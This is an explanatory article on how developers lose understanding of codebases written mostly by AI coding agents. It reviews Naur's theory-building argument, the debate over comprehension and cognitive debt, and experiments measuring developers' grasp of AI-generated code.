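# Loss of human familiarity with codebases written mostly by AI agents

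## What does it mean to know a codebase?

Knowing a codebase means understanding it well enough to explain it, justify its parts and change it safely. Programmers have mostly gained this understanding by writing, repairing and reviewing the code themselves. When AI agents do most of the writing, the people responsible for the system may stop knowing how it works and why it was built that way. Researchers now discuss this loss under names such as comprehension debt and cognitive debt.

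A codebase is all the source code of a software system, with its tests and configuration. An invented example is the billing service of a company that sells subscriptions. Once a month it works out what each customer owes, issues an invoice and charges the customer's card. It has perhaps twenty thousand lines of code, and three engineers maintain it. They keep the code in a version control system, which stores every past version of the files and records who changed which lines and when.

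Suppose the sales department wants to offer annual plans. Without an agent, an engineer reads the code that the request affects, decides where the new behaviour belongs and writes it on a separate copy. She runs the tests, which are small programs that check whether the system still gives the expected results, and fixes what breaks. She then opens a pull request, which submits the change for review before it enters the shared codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the change, asks questions, perhaps requests corrections, and approves it. The engineer merges the change, adding it to the shared codebase, and the company releases the new version.

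A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files and runs tests over many steps on a person's instruction. An engineer using one to add annual plans types a description of the feature. The agent searches the files, writes the code, runs the tests and revises until they pass, and it may also open the pull request. The engineer reads the result closely, skims it or trusts the tests, and then accepts it. Code added this way is agent-written code, whether or not the person who accepted it read it. The request, the tests, the pull request and the merge look much as they did before, but the agent now does the reading and deciding in between, and nothing in the process requires the engineer to do it afterwards.

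### The theory of the program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers chiefly produce knowledge, which they themselves possess, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. The common view was that programmers produce program texts. Naur called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity when she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. The theory need not be abstract, and one can have a theory of how to place the furniture in a room.

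Naur named three abilities that come with having the theory of a program and that its documentation cannot fully replace. The first is relating the program to the real-world activities it serves. A programmer with this ability can say what any part of the billing service corresponds to in the business. She can also find where the program handles a business event, such as a customer upgrading on the twelfth of the month, or say that it doesn't.

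She can also explain why each part is the way it is. Suppose the billing service waits 24 hours before retrying a card payment that timed out. Someone reading the code would see only the delay, but the engineer knows that the bank sometimes confirms a timed-out payment hours later, so an immediate retry could charge the customer twice. Naur thought that every such justification ultimately rests on the programmer's own direct knowledge or estimate, even when she can cite a design rule or a calculation, because somebody has to judge that the rule fits the case.

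Someone who knows a codebase can also respond well to a demand for change. An engineer who knows that the billing service already treats the length of the billing period as a setting will add an annual plan as a monthly plan with a longer period, which takes a few changed lines. One who doesn't know this may add special handling for annual customers in a dozen places. Both versions send correct invoices. Naur observed that there are often many ways to make a change that all produce correct behaviour, but some extend the theory of the program naturally while others are patches stuck onto it. Only someone who has the theory can tell them apart, and a program decays if people keep merging patches into it.

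These three abilities are a more demanding test of familiarity than following the code line by line. Documents help with all three. A one-line comment, for example, could record the reason for the 24-hour wait. But Naur's case against relying on documents was about judging that a new demand resembles what the program already does. He argued that knowing Newton's laws includes recognising that they apply to both a pendulum and a planet, and that nobody can write down criteria for this kind of resemblance, just as nobody can for recognising a face or the taste of a wine.

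He supported the argument with two cases from practice. In one, group B set out to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) for a slightly extended version of a language, starting from group A's compiler. Group B had A's annotated code, extensive written design discussion, and access to A for advice. In several major cases, B proposed extensions that made no use of facilities discussed at length in the documentation and would have wrecked the compiler's structure. Members of A saw the problem at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

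The other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for years, since it was being designed. They diagnosed faults from memory and the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance, but still regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

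The two cases make it plausible that good documents left a gap, which a short exchange with someone who held the theory closed. They don't prove that documents can never suffice, since they are anecdotes, at least partly second-hand, and B did get its compiler built. Naur also thought the theory was inseparable from human beings. His argument for this gives reason to doubt that stated rules can capture the theory, but it is less clear how it applies to a system that learns from examples.

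Naur also argued that a program dies when the team that has its theory and controls its modification dissolves, even if it goes on running and producing useful results. If all three billing engineers resigned tomorrow, next month's invoices would still go out, but when a tax rule changed, nobody could say sensibly what to do about it. Naur called reviving a program from its documentation alone "strictly impossible", though he conceded that the theory would rarely be lost completely. He thought new programmers had to learn it by working alongside people who already had it, much as one learns an instrument under a teacher. Failing that, he advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh, which he thought would cost no more and possibly less.

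*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026), which builds on the 1985 paper, points out that no single developer has ever needed to understand the whole of a system. To change a larger system safely and coordinate their work, the members of a team need to understand enough of it between them. It is normal for one engineer on a team of three not to know how the billing service handles tax, but it becomes a problem if the other two don't know either.

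### Knowledge that nobody paid for separately

Programmers usually pick up this knowledge while doing other work. According to Storey, the effort of writing code from scratch, even messy code, leaves a developer with at least a partial mental model of it. Debugging has a similar effect. An engineer who spends an afternoon finding out why a customer paid twice is unlikely to forget the 24-hour wait. Code review passes knowledge to people who did not write the code. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites separate studies at Google and Microsoft that both found that review doubles the number of files developers know. The paper also stresses that this takes almost no extra work, because teams review each other's changes anyway.

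For the same wages, the company with the billing service therefore got both working software and three people who understood it. It noticed how much effort that understanding took mainly when somebody left. *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) summarises earlier research which found that newcomers need considerable time to understand a project as deeply as a departing core developer, and that projects with more orphaned code (code whose authors have left) have more defects.

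### Attempts to measure it

Before coding agents existed, researchers tried to work out from records who knew which code. Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, proposed a score for each developer and each code element, such as a class or a method, that combines authorship with interaction:

DOK = α₁·FA + α₂·DL + α₃·AC + β·DOI

FA records whether the developer created the element. DL counts her later changes to it, and AC counts changes by other people. DOI, the "degree of interest", is a measure of contact: it rises each time she selects or edits the element in her programming tool and decays as she works on other things. To set the weights, the researchers collected about three months of authorship records and seven working days of interaction data from seven professional developers on a Java system. They then asked each developer to rate randomly chosen elements that she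 had recently touched, from 1 (no knowledge) to 5 (could reproduce the code without looking). That gave 246 ratings, and this equation fitted them best:

rating ≈ 3.29 + 1.10·FA + 0.16·DL − 0.32·ln(1 + AC) + 0.19·ln(1 + DOI)

Having written the first version of the code has the largest weight. An engineer who wrote the function that computes upgrade charges, and hasn't touched it since, would be predicted to rate her knowledge of it at about 4.4. After ten changes by colleagues, the prediction drops to about 3.6. The starting value of 3.29 is presumably high because the sample contained only code that the developers had recently worked with.

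The equation accounted for a quarter of the variation in the ratings, so it left out most of what made a developer feel she knew a piece of code. The interaction term just missed statistical significance. Applied to two developers on another project, the weights gave scores that correlated with their ratings at 0.38. The score was better than authorship alone at finding experts. On 21 packages (groups of related classes) where the two methods named different people, it matched the team's own view in 49% of judgements, against 24% for authorship. It was poor at choosing what to show a newcomer. Three developers looked at the 60 elements on which they scored highest and thought 2 of them would be useful. They would rather have shown the interfaces that other code depends on. Those scored near zero because the people who wrote them seldom needed to open them, so a record of recent contact misses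 code that someone knows well enough not to look up. *Degree-of-Knowledge* (Fritz, Murphy and colleagues, 2013), a later journal version, still reported that the model needed more refinement before it could support knowledge transfer.

The 2009 report incidentally records that developers took in 86 changes by other people for every change they made themselves. Of the about 43 elements a developer was actively working with on a given day, she had written or changed only 11 in the previous three months. Even before AI agents, professional programmers worked with a lot of code that was not theirs, and got to know some of it by reading and using it.

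Authorship measures also assume that a developer's recorded contributions to a piece of code are evidence that she understands it, which *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) calls the authorship inference. The paper acknowledges that this inference was never safe, since people forget what they wrote and paste in snippets they never understood. It is much less reliable when an agent writes the code. If the version control system lists the engineer as author of the annual-plans code, she gets the full 1.10 points for first authorship under the 2009 equation, even if she never opened the files.

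Developers can forget even code they wrote themselves. For the 2018 paper *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked 722 developers from ten open-source projects to pick a file they had worked on and, without checking it, rate how well they knew it from 1 to 9. Of the 78 who replied, the researchers excluded 18, including those who were far off about the file's length or the date of their last edit. They then compared the ratings with project records. Familiarity correlated with the number of days on which the developer had committed changes to the file (rank correlation 0.67) and the share of its current lines the developer had written (0.55), but not with how closely developers said they followed other people's changes to it (0.04).

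Krüger and colleagues estimated how fast developers forget code with a curve from nineteenth-century memory research, R = e^(−t/s), where R is the share a person still remembers, t is the number of days since the last edit, and s is the strength of the memory. Among the 27 developers who had worked on their file on only one day, the median s was 65, which implies a loss of half their familiarity in about 45 days. When asked how long it took to lose half, the whole group gave a median of 30 days and an average of 40. Repeated work on a file slowed the loss, and the curve did not fit developers who had returned to their files.

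All of these numbers are people's estimates of their own memory. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) makes this objection to the survey evidence and proposes a controlled experiment instead. The 45 days are best read as a rough indication of weeks to months. The null result on following other people's changes seems at odds with the finding that review doubles the number of files a developer knows. Some respondents may only have read notifications, as Krüger and colleagues suggest, and a count of files is a poor measure of how well a developer knows them. Neither group of researchers tested the abilities that Naur described. A developer might be able to recite the retry code without knowing why it waits 24 hours, or know why without being able to reproduce the code.

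### What an insider has that an outsider must buy

When agents write the code, a person's main remaining task is often to judge it, and familiarity with the system affects how long that takes. An in-house overseer belongs to the organisation that owns a system and is responsible for checking agents' work on it. An outside reviewer is a competent person with no prior knowledge of the system. Context cost is the time a reviewer must spend learning a system before they can judge a change to it.

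Suppose an agent proposes cutting the time a billing service waits before retrying a payment from 24 hours to one, so that the company collects its money sooner. Every test passes because none simulates a bank that confirms a payment late. An engineer who knows the reason for the wait rejects the change in ten minutes. An outside reviewer might need a day with the payment code and the bank's documentation to reach the same conclusion. Without that day of study, she will probably approve the change, and some customers will pay twice. The insider advantage is the time an in-house reviewer saves and the additional errors she catches, compared with an outside reviewer, because she already knows the system. The two trade off, since an outsider can catch more of the errors by spending longer.

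The advantage is specific to a person, a part of the system, and a time. On the 2018 curve, an engineer who worked on the retry code once, three months ago, would rate her remaining familiarity at about a quarter. But some of what an insider knows doesn't come from the code. The engineer who answered the complaints the last time customers paid twice knows that the bank confirms late, and she would know it even if an agent had written every line of the service.

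## What is the concern, and who raised it?

The first widely read warnings about AI-assisted programming, in 2024, were about the code rather than what its owners knew. In January of that year GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing software projects, published *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), a study of 153 million changed lines written between 2020 and 2023. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, spread quickly towards the end of that period. The study reported that "churn", the share of lines that developers reverted or substantially revised within two weeks, rose from 3.6% in 2021 to 5.5% in 2023. Copied and pasted lines rose from 8.4% to 10.5% of changes. Moved lines, usually a sign that someone is reorganising old code for reuse, fell from 24.8% to 16.9%.

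These figures compare code from different years, not AI-written code with human-written code. The study's 0.98 correlation between churn and Copilot use depends on assumed rates of use, such as 30% for 2023. Nobody asked the developers what they understood. Harding and Kloster came closest to addressing familiarity when they wrote that code from 2023 looked more like the work of an itinerant contributor, who passes through a project and repeats what it already contains. GitClear's follow-up report, *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), covered 211 million lines and reported fourfold growth in cloned code, but this also measures the code rather than developers' understanding of it.

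The consultancy Thoughtworks raised a similar concern in October 2024. In *Complacency with AI-generated code*, it warned that developers check AI suggestions less carefully after a few good experiences, and that the quality of their code may suffer.

At the end of 2024, the engineer and writer Addy Osmani came closer to the later concern in *The 70% problem*. He argued that non-engineers could use AI to get about 70% of the way to a working product quickly, but then got stuck because each fix broke something else in code they didn't understand. Junior engineers, he wrote, also built fragile systems they didn't fully understand. Senior engineers avoided this by continually restructuring the AI's output and questioning its design. In his account, people failed to understand the code because they lacked expertise.

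In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He used it for a way of working in which he accepted every change without reading it and pasted error messages back to the AI until they went away. The code, he wrote, grew "beyond my usual comprehension". He was not raising an alarm, since he thought the method acceptable for throwaway weekend projects. In March he told Willison that he rarely went that far and usually still looked at the code and tried to learn how the pieces worked. Still, his post described an expert choosing to work in a way that left him with working software he did not understand.

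Developers began naming the problem that autumn. In October 2025 the developer Simon Højberg, whom Willison quoted, wrote of the "cognitive debt" of coding with language models and complained that colleagues had only skimmed the code they submitted under their own names. By early November the software trainer Jason Gorman was using "comprehension debt" for what happens when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. jduncan (2025), a blogger who adopted Gorman's phrase, added that the AI's code was often very good, even elegant, and that the problem was how fast the AI produced it. This concern clearly differed from the warnings of 2024 because better code would not resolve it.

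### Storey's student team

Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, brought the term cognitive debt to a wider audience with a blog post on 9 February 2026. Storey argued that even if AI agents write code that is easy to understand, the people responsible for it may have lost track of what the program is meant to do, how it carries out their intentions and how to change it.

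Storey's main example was a team of students building a product in an entrepreneurship course she taught. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code and hurried work, but when Storey went through it with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. In Naur's terms, they could not justify the parts of their program or change it safely.

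This is a single anecdote, told by the teacher who made the diagnosis. She concedes that the code may also have been messy, so the students may have been partly right. She doesn't say in the post how much of the code AI wrote, and a student team can get into the same trouble without AI. Her story illustrates lost understanding well but is weak evidence that AI caused the loss. Many readers have since encountered the story through other people's retellings, which can make it look like several cases.

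Six days later, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, described a similar problem in his own work. Willison (2026) had been prompting entire features into existence on some of his more ambitious projects without reviewing how the AI had built them. This worked surprisingly well, he wrote, but he no longer had a firm idea of what the projects could do and how they worked. Each further feature was harder to reason about, and eventually he could not decide with confidence what to do next. The cause is clearer here than in the student team's case because Willison knew which step he had skipped, though he was reporting only on himself and had chosen to skip it. He did not think the loss always matters. In *Interactive explanations*, published later that month, he wrote that code that fetches some data and prints it in a standard format is simple enough to guess at, but a core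 that has become a black box makes new features hard to plan and eventually slows the work.

By March, Osmani saw this as a problem for senior engineers as well as beginners. His *Comprehension Debt* (2026) defines comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human genuinely understands. He attributed the gap to the speed at which agents produce code. When people wrote code by hand, a senior engineer could review it faster than a junior one could write it, and learned about the system by reading it. With an agent, a junior engineer can generate code faster than a senior one can check it, so expertise alone does not solve the problem. Managers see more pull requests and passing tests, but they cannot tell from their usual metrics that reviewers approved code without understanding it.

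Thoughtworks also shifted its concern from careless checking, the subject of its 2024 entry, to the loss of understanding. *Codebase cognitive debt*, its April 2026 entry, describes the problem as a gap between a system's implementation and the team's shared understanding of how and why it works. It adds that a team that understands its system less well is also worse at directing agents, which further weakens its understanding.

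### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Storey's model extends the metaphor of technical debt, which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in the early 1990s. Technical debt builds up when a shortcut in the code saves time now but makes later changes slower, like interest on a loan. Storey argues that technical debt covers only one of the three places where a software system can go wrong.

Technical debt is in the code. Cognitive debt is the gap between how well a team understands its system and how well it needs to understand it to do its work. Intent debt is a lack of documents or other records that state the system's goals, its constraints and the reasons for its design.

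The billing service shows how they differ. If an agent adds annual plans by inserting special handling for annual customers in a dozen places, that is technical debt. If it writes clean code in one place, but none of the three engineers could say what happens when a customer switches from a monthly to an annual plan mid-month, the team has cognitive debt. In a third case, one engineer knows that annual customers get a longer grace period because the sales department promised it, but she hasn't told anyone or written it down. Because she understands the system, the team is all right until she leaves or an agent removes the rule while simplifying the code.

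Storey thinks each kind of debt can cause the others. Newcomers can't form an accurate picture of a system if nobody recorded its purpose. People who don't understand a system make poor design decisions and can't record the reasons for earlier ones. Messy code is harder to understand. She also expects AI agents to reduce technical debt, because they can tidy code and write tests, but to add to the other two kinds because they work so fast. A team that monitors only code quality could therefore see steady improvement while its members understand the system less and less.

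Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, adopts the model but calls the three debts independent. The disagreement is mostly verbal, since he means that a team can have one without the others, and Storey can accept that while holding that one often leads to another. His more contentious claim is that cognitive debt is fairly easy to reduce because an engineer can ask the agent to explain the code. Storey distrusts such explanations if they replace the team's own effort to understand. Osmani's point about intent is stronger. An agent that finds a 300-millisecond delay in a program cannot tell whether somebody chose it for the user's comfort, took it from a speed test or typed it once and forgot about it. Any reason the agent offers, however plausible, is a guess. This gap also causes more trouble than it used to. A new employee learns unwritten reasons over months of conversation, but an agent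 begins most sessions knowing only what people have written down, so the same problem keeps recurring.

### Four claims in one

Discussions of cognitive debt often combine four claims that need different evidence.

One concern is that the individual engineer never understands the code. An engineer who accepts the annual-plans code without reading it has nothing to forget, whereas the developers in the 2018 study by Krüger and colleagues once knew their code and gradually forgot it. Researchers now tend to use the term "comprehension debt" only for this individual gap, although Gorman and Osmani both defined it more broadly. Willison's experience is an example of this gap.

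A separate claim is that teams lose their shared understanding of the code. This doesn't necessarily happen when individuals lose familiarity with it, because colleagues can cover one another's gaps. It can also happen when individuals know their own code well. For example, three engineers might each understand their own part of a billing service while none of them knows how the parts fit together. Storey describes her students as being in this position or a worse one.

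Another claim is that nobody records the reasons for decisions. With agents, there was sometimes no human reason to record. Osmani imagines someone asking why two services communicate through a queue, when the answer is that an agent suggested it and it seemed fine. Naur assumed that somebody had judged each part of a program to be right for its purpose, even if that person had since left, but for some agent-written code nobody made that judgment.

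The last claim is that general coding skill decays when people stop practising it. The claims about individuals, teams and records concern a particular codebase and together describe the loss of familiarity, whereas programmers take skill from one codebase to the next. A programmer whose skills have faded may still remember why the billing service waits 24 hours before retrying a payment, and an excellent programmer who is new to the service may not know. Losing skill also affects familiarity, because someone who reads code badly will take longer to learn any system and will judge an agent's work less well. But evidence of one loss is not evidence of the other. In his March essay, Osmani supports his argument about codebases with a trial in which engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, which is closer to a test of skill.

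### What practitioners describe

By autumn 2026 there were enough accounts of the problem for researchers to review them. In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed the grey literature, which is material published without peer review, such as blog posts and company articles. Between May and September they searched Google for phrases like "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding" together with terms for software development and AI. They also searched particular sites, followed references, asked an AI model to find more articles, and added pieces they had saved.

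This gave them 135 candidates. Pairs of researchers kept the 92 that were in English, publicly available and about software work, and that discussed missing understanding with some reflection, evidence or examples. They then gave each source 0 to 2 points on each of five questions: whether its author was identifiable and had relevant expertise, whether it supported its claims, whether it separated evidence from opinion, whether it fell within the review period, and whether it aimed to inform rather than to sell. Sources needed 5 points out of 10, and 76 reached that score. This threshold was low because the researchers had already excluded anything from outside the period, so every candidate presumably started with two points. An article by a competent author with no evidence could pass.

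Of the 76 sources, 58 were articles by practitioners and 11 came from companies or vendors. The rest were five preprints, an industry report and a technical document. The sources date from February 2025 to September 2026. The most in any month was 16, in March 2026, just after Storey's post.

The writers describe developers who cannot explain code they merged, even though it passes every test. They say polished code tempts people to assume that somebody understood it. The causes they give include agents that write faster than people can follow, reviews that become shallower as the volume of code grows, and managers who reward speed. One of them observes that what an agent worked out about the code is lost when its session ends, whereas part of a departing senior engineer's understanding survives in colleagues' memories, notes and old messages.

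Practitioners also say that, as a result, engineers avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, a small group ends up handling everything that needs deep knowledge, and newcomers find nobody who can explain why the code is as it is. One writer contrasts a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Practitioners propose remedies ranging from smaller changes to quizzes before merging. Tavantzis and colleagues noticed a possible vicious circle in these accounts, in which people who accept an agent's code without thinking lose track of their system and then have to rely on the agent for decisions they can no longer judge. They point out that nobody has yet studied whether this happens.

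The review catalogues what people report, and the researchers deliberately gave no frequencies, so it can't show how common any of this is. People who write blog posts may be unusually enthusiastic or unusually sceptical about AI. The search terms also mostly describe the problem, so developers who hadn't noticed one had little chance of being included. The sources are less independent than their number suggests, because many of them respond to Storey's post. She is one of the review's nine authors, and its working definition of cognitive debt comes from her article. The researchers dropped sources that merely restated her position, but some overlap remains. One article, which they list separately from her own posts, describes engineers blaming "messy code, poor architecture, hurried implementations", but those are Storey's words about her students.

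### Is it a new problem?

Some practitioners think that the concern describes an old failing. One article in the review calls cognitive debt a human problem that AI amplifies. After her first post, Storey heard from several commenters, among them Michael Würsch, who thought that it reflected poor engineering discipline. On their view, clear specifications, rigorous reviews, thorough testing and explicit documentation should prevent the loss. (A more radical response is that forgetting code is progress; Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, calls cognitive debt a lament.)

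The history of programming largely supports their view. Developers have long copied solutions from websites without understanding them and built on libraries whose code they never saw. The compiler Naur described lost its structure decades before coding agents existed, and the professionals whom Fritz and colleagues studied in 2009 already worked mostly with other people's code.

Storey accepts that the problem is old and agrees in principle about discipline, but argues that the gap can now grow faster and is harder to notice. AI makes it easier to produce new structure, so even a disciplined team has to hold back deliberately for its understanding to keep up. This is persuasive up to a point, but faster production doesn't by itself leave a team with too little understanding. The team needs to understand the code well enough for the work it has to do, and for some code that takes very little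 understanding.

A more distinctive argument is that people may not notice the loss. When an agent writes the code, the author's name in the version history is a much weaker sign that anyone has understood it. People may also misjudge their own understanding. Storey cites research by Shaw and Nave, who found that accepting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, which they call cognitive surrender, raised people's confidence even when the AI was wrong. *Agents and Acquiring Debt* adds that in the best case teams take on technical debt knowingly, whereas nobody even brings up the debt an agent creates.

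It is less clear how long the loss stays hidden. Osmani says that none of an organisation's usual measurements capture it. A contributor to the review expects it to show up eventually, as teams take longer to recover from failures and more of their changes cause failures. Both could be right if the signs appear late. But if the loss may stay hidden until something breaks, it is also hard to disprove from experience, because a team with no trouble might understand its code or might not have needed to yet. Telling these apart requires asking developers about code they accepted from an AI and comparing their answers with those of people who wrote the code themselves.

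## Do developers understand less of code that an AI wrote for them?

Before 2026, researchers seldom compared how well developers understand code an AI wrote for them with how well they understand their own. Decades of experiments had tested code comprehension, but the researchers usually prepared the code themselves, since it seemed safe to assume that programmers understand what they write. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reviewed 95 of those experiments and found none that tested people on their own code.

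In four of the six relevant experiments so far, people who used AI understood or remembered less than people who didn't. The other two showed no clear difference. The tests vary widely in how closely they match what a maintainer of the billing service would need to know.

### Finding planted errors

Oertel and colleagues gave 35 people, from undergraduates to professional developers, three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices from customer type and order size. Each person did one task with a chat model, did another without it, and only read the description of the remaining one. They learned which condition applied after reading the description, so most could not skim it expecting the AI to do the work. Because the same people worked in all three conditions, differences in ability between groups could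 not produce the result.

The researchers ran their own tests on each solution and had participants fix any that failed. They then planted four errors in each of the participant's two solutions, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. A typical error changed a plus to a minus or reversed a condition, and the program still compiled. Participants, who had not been told about this part in advance, had to find the errors by reading the code without running it.

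| | Own code | Code produced with the chat model | Unseen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The estimated seconds come from a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between tasks. Compared with their own code, participants needed an estimated 28% longer per error in code from the chat model and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. (One sentence in the paper reverses the second comparison, but the tables are clear.) The difference between own code and chat-model code is less certain. It only just reached statistical significance, and the data are consistent with participants needing anywhere from 1% to 38% less time in their own code than in the chat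 model's.

The evidence for a gap between chat-model code and unseen code is much stronger. Most of the unseen solutions also came from a language model, so participants seem to have learned something from prompting for code, judging it and fitting it in. This bears on whether an in-house overseer understands the code any better than an outside reviewer. The comparison is slightly uneven because the unseen code contained an extra error.

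Some of the advantage of having written the code came from remembering it. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chat-model code. Someone who remembers typing a minus can spot a plus without working out what the line does. The researchers accept that they may have partly measured recall, but point out that participants who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster. This is weak evidence that the test measured understanding, because people who remember their code well probably also feel that they understand it.

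Participants finished the programming in 14.5 minutes on average with the chat model, against almost 25 without it. They saved about ten minutes and later lost about thirty seconds, but they also missed a fifth of the errors instead of about a ninth. The researchers call this a small debt, promptly repaid. That seems right for a single short function that somebody checks once. But engineers return to the code of a billing service many times, and missing an error there can lose them far more than ten minutes.

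The experiment also gives some evidence on whether people notice that they understand less. Before the error search, 33 participants rated how well they understood each solution on a scale from 1 to 5. Eighteen gave both solutions the same rating, twelve rated their own code higher, and three rated the chat model's code higher. Each additional point was associated with about 20% less time per error, so the ratings were informative. After the researchers revealed the purpose of the experiment, all participants agreed that they generally understood generated code less well, though knowing the purpose may have influenced their answers. Participants did not compensate by checking generated code more. Screen recordings show that they ran the program and its tests about as often in both conditions, and ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially.

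### Building a website with an agent

Coding agents write code directly into a developer's files, whereas people who use a chat model have to move the code there themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this with 54 computer science students from two American colleges. The students had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, with each player placing two symbols per turn. They worked in three files, for the page's structure (HTML), its appearance (CSS) and the game's logic (JavaScript).

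The researchers randomly gave each student one of two assistants, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model. The first was an agent that edited the student's files and showed the edits for the student to accept or reject. The second was a chatbot that could not see the files, offered only generic snippets of a few lines and refused to write the game. The researchers chose to provide this limited chatbot instead of banning AI because participants often break such bans. The study therefore compares letting an agent write the code to writing most of it oneself with some help on syntax.

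Agent users built more accurate games and finished sooner. All the students then answered twelve questions about their own code without being able to look at it, apart from any snippets in the questions. A language model tailored the questions to each student's files. Agent users scored lower on three of the four types:

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these functions, page elements and style rules are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
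| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed in a given way? | 74% | 75% |

The two groups differed most on the question that matters least, which asked which of two snippets was in the file. Both snippets do the same thing, so a wrong answer shows only that someone has forgotten the code's wording. The agent users' score is still striking, since guessing would give about 50%. The question about purpose comes closer to testing Naur's requirement that a programmer can explain the parts of a program. The question about changes comes closest to testing whether someone can change a system safely, and the two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

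There are two other reasons for caution. First, one question about purpose asked how a style rule picks the elements it applies to, which a programmer can answer from general knowledge of CSS. Chatbot users may have done better partly because they had just practised the language. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap was widest for the JavaScript file, which holds the game's logic (64% for agent users against 95% for chatbot users). Second, agent users had more code to remember. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, against 83 for chatbot users, partly because their games met more of the requirements.

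The students then had 20 minutes to extend their games with a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone used the restricted chatbot, and only 16% said afterwards that they had expected a task of this kind. The former agent users did about as well as the others, though they should have done worse if poor understanding makes code hard to change. They scored an estimated four points out of a hundred higher, with a margin of error of about twenty points either way.

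To explain this, the researchers used a model to estimate two opposing effects. Agent users started from a more complete game, which raised their extension-task scores by about 18 points, but their weaker comprehension lowered those scores by about 20. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the first game, the agent users scored lower.

That reversal is less solid than the raw result because the researchers randomized which assistant each student used, but not how accurate the first game was. Chatbot users with more background knowledge built better games, whereas agent users built accurate games whatever they knew. Comparing students whose first games were equally accurate therefore tends to compare strong chatbot users with average agent users, which makes the agent look worse. The researchers also adjusted for each student's score on a background quiz, which removes some of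 the bias but probably not all. The experiment firmly shows that agent users remembered less and explained less. Whether it also shows that this made their code harder to change depends on the statistical model.

Agent users mostly knew that they understood less. They rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups these ratings tracked actual scores. They still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite believing that this would be "detrimental in the long run". People in this setting noticed the loss and accepted it, contrary to the worry that nobody sees it. But the students gave their ratings minutes after finishing and had no colleagues' code to keep track of.

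### Two days later

In both experiments, participants answered the questions within the same session. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested students again after 48 hours. They analysed results from 55 undergraduates near the start of a computer science degree in Australia, who had 30 minutes to complete three short functions in C. Twenty-nine could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.5, and the other 26 could use Google with its AI features switched off.

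The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the programming tasks, against 69% for the others. On ten questions about the tasks, answered from memory, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later, the scores on the same questions were 39% and 52%. For one question, students had to reproduce a line of code they had submitted. Immediately after the tasks, 85% of the Google users did so accurately, but only 48% of the ChatGPT users did. After 48 hours, the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the ChatGPT users could not recall any part of a line, against 4% of the Google users.

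Neither group's overall score fell much between the two tests, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less initially rather than forgotten faster. But both tests used the same questions, and answering questions from memory helps people remember the material. The first test may have reduced forgetting in both groups, which would make the second a poor measure of what people remember two days after ordinary work.

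The Google users also spent longer on the tasks, an average of 24 minutes against 16 for the ChatGPT users, and may have remembered more for that reason. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for time because the tool determined much of it. This makes sense for judging the effect of adopting the tool, since working faster is part of that effect. But it leaves open whether the ChatGPT users would have remembered as much if they had spent the saved time studying the code.

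Their questions also covered both details of the submitted solutions and general programming concepts, so part of the gap concerns learning C. However, an earlier experiment with Python beginners, which Bergh and Vassar cite, found that AI help did not significantly reduce how much students retained, either immediately or a week later.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning more directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. According to Oertel and colleagues, 52 developers worked with a Python library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them, and those who had AI assistance scored lower on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had delegated the writing of code. Osmani used similar evidence in his essay on comprehension debt. The quiz did not test whether developers understood their own code, which Balepur and colleagues treat as separate from this kind of learning.

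### Working in code that already exists

Professional developers mostly change existing systems, and two of the experiments had people do that. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao and colleagues, 2026), 15 people worked in an existing codebase with and without GitHub Copilot. According to Oertel and colleagues, Copilot improved their performance on the tasks but not their comprehension of the codebase. This result does not show that Copilot reduced their comprehension.

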